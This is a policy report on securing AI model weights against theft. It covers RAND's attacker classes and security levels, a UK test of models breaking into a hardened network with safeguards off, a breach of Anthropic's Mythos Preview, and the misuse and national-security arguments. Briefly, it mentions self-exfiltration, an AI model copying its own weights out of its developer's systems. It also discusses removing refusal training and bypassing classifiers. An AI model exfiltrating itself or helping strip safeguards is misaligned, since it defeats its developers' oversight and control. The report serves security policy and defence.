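# Model weight security requirements: why rival camps support them and where the agreement weakens

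## What model weights are and what it means to secure them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A weight security requirement is a law, standard or published commitment that obliges a developer to protect its weights from theft, tampering or unauthorised transfer. Supporters of these requirements disagree about most other questions in AI policy, including what the main danger is. Exactly what they agree on depends on what the file contains, what a thief could do with it and how hard it is to guard.

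### How training produces weights, and what a copy is worth

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries, describes training as repeated correction. The developer feeds the network an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In the textbook form of the rule, each weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. A large model goes through billions or trillions of examples. No engineer chooses the resulting weights, and nobody can reproduce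 them without the data, chips and methods used in training.

The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then adjust the same numbers further in post-training, to make the model better at particular tasks and more likely to decline harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

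Running a finished model costs far less than training it, and someone who steals the weights pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than eleven trillion words of output.

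A thief can also keep using stolen weights indefinitely. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The copy has no link to the developer's servers, so the developer cannot switch it off, repair its flaws or see who is using it. The copy does become outdated as the developer builds successors, because it stays roughly as capable as when it was stolen unless the thief trains it further.

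Weights do nothing by themselves. According to RAND, a thief also needs computing power for inference (running the model) and the architecture, the plan that determines how the numbers fit together, which the thief might steal separately or infer from the structure of the weights. In practice, the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so the thief also needs enough chips to hold them, software that spreads the work across those chips, and engineers who can get the system running. A state or a large company already has all of this. Getting it is a real obstacle for a lone criminal, though renting computing power makes it easier.

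A thief who takes only the weights also does not get the finished product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters that screen what goes in and out. The thief has to rebuild whichever of these parts they want, and can leave out the filters.

### Theft, access, distillation, insights and open release

Public discussion often conflates five events that differ in what is transferred and in what a developer can do afterwards. Strictly defined, weight theft means someone copies the file out of the developer's control without permission. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee. Self-exfiltration has the same result, but the AI model itself copies its weights out of the developer's systems.

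Unauthorised access to a hosted model is a lesser loss than theft of its weights. Most commercial models are hosted, which means the weights stay on the developer's servers while customers send requests and receive answers. An intruder with a stolen password or access key can use the model as a customer would, on the developer's chips and subject to the developer's filters, until somebody notices and cuts off access.

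Distillation can spread a model's abilities even if nobody steals its weights. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student learns to imitate it. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way by training an existing model on as few as 1,000 examples. They also note that distillation cannot by itself push beyond the best existing model, because it needs a teacher. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation. Developers defend against it by monitoring how customers use the service and limiting what the service reveals.

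Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how needed to train a model. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stolen weights give immediate use of one model, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model its new owner trains, if that owner has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. An insight may also be short enough to pass on in conversation, unlike terabytes of weights.

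Finally, in an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Short of this, developers can keep a model entirely private, offer it through an app, let other companies' software send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) without handing over the weights. They can also go further than open release and publish the training data and code too.

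Copies of a model's weights cannot be recalled after either theft or open release. With open release, though, the developer chooses the moment and can prepare, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data or by testing what the model does once someone has stripped out its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues conclude that stolen weights would pose similar risks to openly released ones, but potentially without any of these precautions having been taken, and that the stolen models would on average be more capable. Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND observes, there is no value in guarding particular copies, because anyone can download them.

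### RAND's framework of attacks, attackers and security levels

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND wanted to give companies and governments a common vocabulary for describing this, and drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials, security specialists and senior staff of leading AI companies. It defined five classes of attacker, listed the ways someone could steal weights, estimated which class could manage which attack, and used those estimates to derive five levels of protection.

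The list has 38 attack vectors in nine groups. Fifteen of them, in four groups, are the staples of ordinary hacking:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw that the victim has not yet patched or that the software's maker does not yet know about;
- compromising credentials, e.g. by tricking an employee or finding an exposed password;
- undermining the access control system itself, for instance by breaking its encryption;
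- bypassing that system, typically through a misconfigured server or a forgotten copy of the data.

Five more are specific to AI, including flaws in the software developers use to build models, prompts that cause a system to execute code, distillation, and model extraction, which means reconstructing a model from its answers. RAND counts distillation because its subject is the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, which is broader than theft alone.

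The other 18 vectors extend well beyond the usual work of an IT department. Three involve unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or reading the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. Seven are physical, ranging from a planted device to an armed break-in and a military takeover. Three exploit suppliers. Five concern people: bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressure on the organisation as a whole, and approved access to it.

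Attackers have already used most of these methods against some organization, if not an AI company. The intruders who breached the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a patch had come out. The thieves who took customer data from the retailer Target got in through its heating and ventilation contractor. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, an amount comparable to a frontier model's weights, through a single faulty access token. There are fewer real cases of the AI-specific attacks, and most of the experts agreed that nobody knows how feasible they are. Each group of attacks offers an independent path to the weights, so strong defenses against one group don't make up for weak defenses against another.

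The experts then scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic defences. Each security measure went into the lowest security level whose attacker could carry out the attack it is meant to stop. Eight vectors were judged likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for state-backed ones, so a company needs to defend against those eight only if it is worried about states. The table shows the result, with the attacker definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

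| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; access logs; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; encryption in transit; outside security reviews |
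| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent layers |
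| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The security levels are not evenly spaced. The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3 and again between SL4 and SL5. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 addresses, but only a handful of the kind SL5 addresses. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

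Some of the measures at the higher levels take advantage of the file's size. The weights are terabytes and an answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes, so a physical cap on outgoing data can make theft very slow without blocking answers. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to transfer, and it would have to compete with legitimate traffic. Another weakness is that encrypted weights normally have to be decrypted before a chip can use them. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that shields the data even during processing. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the strategic next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use.

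The security levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Their views converged significantly on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought that the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. They also argued heatedly about the cap on outgoing data, which some considered incredibly useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. They disagreed as well on whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A later effort to write an SL5 standard addresses that problem.

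RAND examined the copying of weights but not tampering, meaning secret changes to a model that stays where it is. A weight security requirement may cover both. RAND's security levels describe what each degree of protection takes, not which models need it. Legislators decide that, as do companies through their own policies.

### The record so far

Weights of leading models have leaked before. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The LLaMA case shows that a company has limited control over a file once it has shared it with a large group of outsiders, but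 provides little evidence about how well a company can guard a file it keeps to itself.

No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by infiltrating Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed case seems to have come to light since. The nearest candidate is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that a financially motivated criminal group took account and billing information in the first breach, along with "secrets", the credentials that let people and programs into other systems. In the second, intruders reached development machines through an outside cloud provider and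 took datasets and "other AI-related data". That description leaves open whether they took weights.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are well protected. Most intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who wants to use a model quietly also has no reason to reveal the theft. Thefts may therefore have happened without being detected or disclosed, so the case for weight security requirements has to rest mainly on what theft would lead to.

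### Three camps and the no-regret test

The supporters disagree on this last point. The misuse-focused camp worries mainly about people using AI for serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The national-security camp worries mainly that a rival state will gain military, intelligence or economic advantage from AI. The misalignment-focused camp worries mainly that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend and escape human control. Many people hold more than one of these views, but the three lead to different policies often enough to be worth distinguishing.

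A no-regret measure is a policy worth having whichever of these three accounts of AI risk is right. To test a requirement, we assume each account in turn is correct and ask whether the requirement would reduce the danger that account describes, and what harm it would do, including to things the other two camps care about. The requirement passes if it would do more good than harm under all three accounts. This is stricter than asking whether it does good on average. A rule that prevented a lot of misuse but left the world somewhat worse off if the misalignment account were true would fail, even though its average effect might well be good.

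Shared support is not enough for a requirement to pass, since people can back the same rule while expecting incompatible things from it. The camps may also disagree about whether an effect is a benefit or a drawback. Strict security slows research, which the national-security camp has reason to count as a drawback but parts of the misalignment-focused camp might welcome. Whether a requirement passes can also depend on the level of protection. Keeping weights off laptops burdens a company very little, and it is hard to see who would regret it. RAND says that measures from SL4 upwards demand significant sacrifices of productivity and convenience, so a requirement at that level needs larger benefits under each of the three accounts.

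## The misuse case: a stolen model has no safeguards

Companies that sell access to powerful AI models use safeguards to stop customers from doing serious harm with them. Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the company running the model itself, which is the misuse-focused camp's main reason for guarding weights. The camp argues that the safeguards no longer restrain a criminal who has the weights, and that the developer can do nothing afterward to change that.

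### Which safeguards a thief leaves behind

The main safeguard inside a model is refusal training, the part of post-training that makes it decline harmful requests. Other safeguards run outside the model, such as classifiers, which are programs that filter requests and answers. The developer also monitors accounts over time, restricts suspicious ones and bans the worst.

These measures are imperfect, but they help considerably. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals and closer monitoring to accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic has blocked scientists who, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

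A thief avoids the classifiers and account monitoring because they run on the developer's servers. Anthropic offers one model with two sets of safeguards. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable is the version for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

A stolen model keeps its refusal training, because that training is part of the weights, but further training can undo it at a tiny fraction of the cost of pre-training. Some thieves could skip this step by stealing a version with reduced safety training, which developers make to test what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using a "helpful-only" version to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. A weight security requirement that covered only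 the version on sale would leave out these versions, which a criminal would most want.

Theft also prevents the developer from correcting its mistakes. A developer that discovers a new way of misusing a hosted model can tighten the safeguards for every customer at once. Anthropic, for example, launched Opus 5.5 with a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and intended to refine its classifiers afterwards. A developer can't update a stolen copy, even if it later learns that the model is more dangerous than it thought.

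Anthropic treats weight theft as a misuse problem. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists controls against it, along with classifiers and access controls, among the measures against chemical and biological weapons.

### Cyberattacks: the December 2026 test

The danger of losing safeguards depends on what a model can do without them. The best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is roughly how a thief would use them.

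The models had to break into Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate zones for corporate systems, management and research, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. Each model started without an account on the network, using a computer that could reach it. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

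Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed a simulated attack on even a small, weakly defended network until April.

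The test was easier in several ways than a real break-in. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly with the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

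*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but does not report successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two findings are compatible, since a well-built network that nobody is monitoring still lacks an important part of its defence.

AISI nevertheless thinks its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

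The misuse case does not depend on anything this strong. Criminals choose their targets, and many hospitals, schools and small companies probably have weaker defences than Zero Energy had, often with nobody monitoring them at night. A model that fails against the best-defended networks could still do a lot of damage to weaker ones.

### Biological weapons: a high rating and a null result

The evidence on biology is much less clear. Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It found that Opus 5.5 shared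 several weaknesses with the earlier Mythos 5.1 that limited its ability to replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards, which a thief could remove.

Treating a model as CB-1 is a precaution and does not mean that Anthropic has seen a novice make a weapon with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test of that. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

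The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, and AI made no significant difference to it. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of each task on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

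This result is evidence against the biological part of the misuse case, especially because the models ran without classifiers, much as stolen ones would. It also suggests that a lack of laboratory skill was a bigger obstacle than a lack of information. But so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

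The trial's design could overstate or understate the risk. Real novices would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do. But a group able to steal a frontier model might also be able to recruit a trained biologist, who could notice when the model was wrong and ask better questions. The trial did not measure how much AI would help such a person.

For now, the misuse case rests mostly on cyberattacks. The danger from biological attacks is less certain, but they could kill far more people, so many in this camp are unwilling to wait for better evidence.

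### Can criminals afford to run a stolen model?

A frontier model will not run on a home computer, and sceptics argue that this puts a stolen one out of most criminals' reach. Hosted models are cheap partly because many customers share the same chips. AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, used 73.1 million tokens for $168, or about $2.30 per million. A thief, by contrast, has to pay for the chips even when they are idle.

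To estimate roughly what the thief would spend, suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need at least 15 to hold the weights and in practice would rent two servers with eight chips each. At $4 an hour per chip, the servers would cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would cost about $1,000, provided the stolen model ran as fast as the hosted one. The size and the rental price are assumptions, but even at ten times the cost, an attack would come to $10,000. RAND's crime syndicate, with up to $1 million to spend on a single operation, could afford many such attacks.

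Money is therefore a weak barrier to organised crime. Skill is a stronger one, because someone has to get the model working across several servers. A cloud company might also notice what its customer is doing. But only one group needs to solve these problems. It could then sell access to other criminals, who would need neither chips nor engineers, as some ransomware groups already do with their software. So although the hardware objection rules out a lone amateur as the first user of a stolen model, an amateur could still buy access later.

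### Abuse without theft, and the Mythos Preview breach

Criminals can sometimes abuse a hosted model through ordinary access, and Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Theft would add to the danger partly because the host could no longer detect and respond to abuse. Anthropic could discover these cases because it hosted the models. A host that finds abuse can close the account, warn the victims and adjust its safeguards. If the same people had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic would probably have known nothing about it.

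An incident in April 2026 shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. A private online group that gathered information about unreleased AI models gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. When Bloomberg published the story, the group still had access and had been using the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond one outside vendor's environment.

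This was a serious security failure, but it was not weight theft, because the group used the model where it was hosted and did not copy the weights. Once Anthropic closed off that route, the group would keep the answers it had already received but could no longer query the model.

Anthropic later described an incident that may be the same one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had improperly obtained a credential for its models. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights.

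Unauthorised access can therefore bypass some safeguards too, so it differs less from theft than it first appears. The main remaining difference is that the developer can cut off access. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it could not have done so if the contractors had copied the weights.

### Would a free model do just as well?

Criminals have little reason to steal a model if they can download one that serves their purpose. The misuse case for guarding a particular model therefore depends on it being better than any that is freely available.

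The AISI test suggests that a fairly small advantage can matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while its successors did so in every run they completed. A criminal with a free model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol would gain a lot by stealing GPT-6 Astra, but the gain would last only until open models reached the same level. This camp has no good reason to demand expensive protection for a model that open models already match. A requirement designed to prevent misuse should concentrate on the most capable models and relax for each one as open models catch up.

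### The level of security this camp needs

If the main adversaries are criminals, the misuse-focused camp needs SL3, the lowest level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Insiders matter because both accounts of the April incident involve contractors.

Even people who worry only about crime have reason to want models protected from states. A state that steals a model might sell it, pass it to a friendly armed group or fail to guard its own copy, so a developer that stops every criminal syndicate but not states may only delay a syndicate getting the model. Hacking tools have leaked from a state in a similar way. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks the WannaCry attack had used one of them to disrupt British hospitals. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which suggests that states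 sometimes behave like criminals themselves.

The strength of this argument depends on what states would do with a stolen model. A government that wants an advantage over its rivals has good reason to keep the model to itself, since sharing it would give others the same capability and might reveal the theft. States that need money or rely on outside hackers seem most likely to let a model spread, and SL4 addresses many of the kinds of operations they would run. Misuse alone is a much weaker argument for SL5, because a state prepared to spend up to $1 billion on stealing one model is unlikely to hand it to criminals, although it could still lose control of it.

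Another reason to regard SL3 as a minimum is that RAND defined its classes of attacker in 2024, and models like GPT-6.2 Astra may let a small group do work that used to take a large one. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the size of this effect is unknown. If it is large, a syndicate could soon attempt some operations that RAND expected only from states, and this camp would need SL4 just to stop criminals.

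## The national-security case: theft hands a rival the lead

The national-security camp sees states as the main adversary. Its members write mostly about the United States and China, and they worry that a rival government could cheaply copy a model that took years to build. *In the AI Race With China, Don't Forget About Security*, an op-ed summary from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, warns that China could use powerful AI for military, intelligence or repressive purposes.

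### What theft does to a lead

A lead is the time a rival would need to match the most advanced developer. The United States has tried to lengthen its lead by investing heavily and restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The chip controls work largely by making models harder to train, but a thief who takes finished weights does not have to train them.

How long a theft helps a rival depends on what the rival does next. If a rival nine months behind steals the leader's newest model, the gap closes that day. But the rival would have built an equally good model itself nine months later, so the copy gives it no advantage after that, and by then the leader has a newer model. Nine months might still be long enough for an intelligence agency to break into networks it could not otherwise reach. The gain lasts longer if the rival steals each new model in turn, or if the stolen model speeds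 up the rival's own research.

### Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, could plausibly arrive by 2027.

Aschenbrenner compared stealing an AI model's weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Real atomic espionage gave away less. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium, a step with no equivalent for a rival that steals weights.

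He conceded that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just before an "intelligence explosion" in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace. China could then start the same process even if it had been far behind, and the United States would lose its lead. He also argued that companies had to begin securing their weights years before such a model existed, because the work requires new hardware and differently designed data centres.

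His demands went far beyond normal corporate security:

- data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases, including those that run finished models as well as those that train them;
- researchers working in rooms built for classified material, with security clearances and constant monitoring;
- sign-off by several people before anyone runs code;
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA) to break in.

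Aschenbrenner thought companies could not do this without the government. A security expert had told him that even after a private crash programme, China would probably still get the weights if that was its top priority. He does not name the expert or explain the estimate, so this is weak evidence by itself, though it fits RAND's view of SL5.

He also answered the complaint that strict security would slow American research, arguing that it is better to keep a lead while moving at 90% speed than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. That comparison assumes that everything will be stolen without strict security, but a fairer one would allow for the chance that no theft happens. With a nine-month lead, the leader loses about 1.2 months of progress a year to a 10% slowdown, and up to nine months if its newest model is stolen. On those figures, strict security is worth the slowdown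 if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than about 13 percentage points. The threshold is higher if the lead is shorter, or if the damage from theft is temporary while the lost research time is not.

### How his forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner was right that models would soon take over part of AI research. His other forecasts have been less accurate or are hard to check.

He predicted that within 12 to 24 months American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China. That period ended in June 2026, but public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. He expected the breakthroughs to involve methods such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and thought China might be stuck without them. OpenAI released its first reasoning model trained this way in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1,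 four months later and published its method. China caught up on this technique quickly, but there is no public proof that it did so through espionage.

He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and open models to fall further behind. The best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, are only months behind. The secrets may have leaked, as he feared, or he may have overestimated how much of a lead secrecy could provide.

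His low opinion of company security has better support. He wrote that the weights were not on track to be safe even from North Korea. The intruders in the Mythos Preview breach needed far fewer resources than a state has, although they copied no weights.

### Arnold's case for military-grade security

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, reached similar conclusions a year later and proposed rules to go with them. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to require AI companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold values transparency and has written books about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but he argues that disclosure cannot stop a foreign intelligence service. In his view, the government treats the leading AI companies as ordinary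 businesses even though rival spies already treat them as strategic sites.

Arnold would match the rules to the danger of each model. Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and run safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy around especially sensitive assets such as weights. High-risk models would require government-audited data centres, staff with federal clearances, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. A model's tier would depend on how well it can make autonomous decisions and plan strategically, whether it could have both civilian and military uses, and whether it keeps its goals when someone tries to change them. The last criterion is a concern of the misalignment-focused camp, so Arnold's highest tier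 would cover some models for reasons unrelated to China.

The proposal could seriously weaken the lead it is meant to protect. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, and American AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Excluding them from the most advanced work could drive some to competitors abroad. Arnold limits the clearance rule to high-risk models, but those are the models where a company most needs its best people. In return for companies' compliance, he wants the government to help pay for security as a strategic investment.

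### What US officials have asked for

US policy has adopted much of this camp's view of the threat but little of what it proposes in response. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, directs the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to work with leading developers so that companies can protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. That passage sets no security level or deadline. The plan also requires data centres for military and intelligence use to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This is close to SL5, but it covers the government's own use of AI, not the companies' commercial data centres. LawAI, a legal research institute, explicitly linked the plan's emphasis on security at AI companies to Aschenbrenner's warning.

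In June 2025 Representative Darin LaHood introduced a bill that would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". According to Congress.wiki (2025), the playbook would identify the assets whose theft would do the most harm, such as weights and core insights. It would also cover when the danger might call for heavy government involvement, including a contingency plan for highly secure AI systems run by the government. MeriTalk reported that the Senate version called for advice on vetting staff, counterintelligence and preventing sabotage. The defence act that became law in December 2025 has a similar provision, Section 6601, which according to Lawfare directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-states.

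The newest presidential document is more cautious about imposing requirements on companies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, makes it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That access is subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, an acknowledgement that the government could itself leak a model. The order also rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing.

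Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would eventually find the situation unbearable and order a security crackdown. So far it has mainly offered developers advice and cooperation, though it sets stricter conditions for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon.

### A stolen model can now do AI research

When Aschenbrenner wrote, a stolen model could answer questions and write short programs. Today it could also work as a research assistant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) finish, without human help, the work that the company's researchers assign them. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

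From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise does not measure model improvement alone, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

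Finishing assigned tasks is also different from having good ideas. OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the report sampled, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model's effect on the overall pace of research matters more to a rival than any single completion rate. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it ran no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

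If the whole speed-up came from AI and a rival had nothing comparable, the leader would make 1.9 years of progress at the old pace while the rival made one. The gap would grow by almost eleven months every year. The rival could get the same help by stealing the model, which could stop the gap from widening. This calculation overstates the effect, because Chinese companies have capable agents of their own, but it explains why a theft now could matter long after the stolen model is out of date.

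The rival would also need a great deal of computing power. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. Giving 1,000 researchers the same help would cost $2.4 million a day. A large state can afford that, but may struggle to get the chips if export controls are working. Chip controls therefore limit what a thief can do with stolen weights, so theft hands over less of the lead than Aschenbrenner's scenario suggests.

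### Why this camp needs SL4 or SL5

A state can spend far more on theft than the crime syndicates SL3 is meant to stop. An operation of the kind SL4 addresses costs up to $10 million, so a government that succeeded only on its tenth attempt would still have spent less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. This camp therefore treats SL4 as the minimum.

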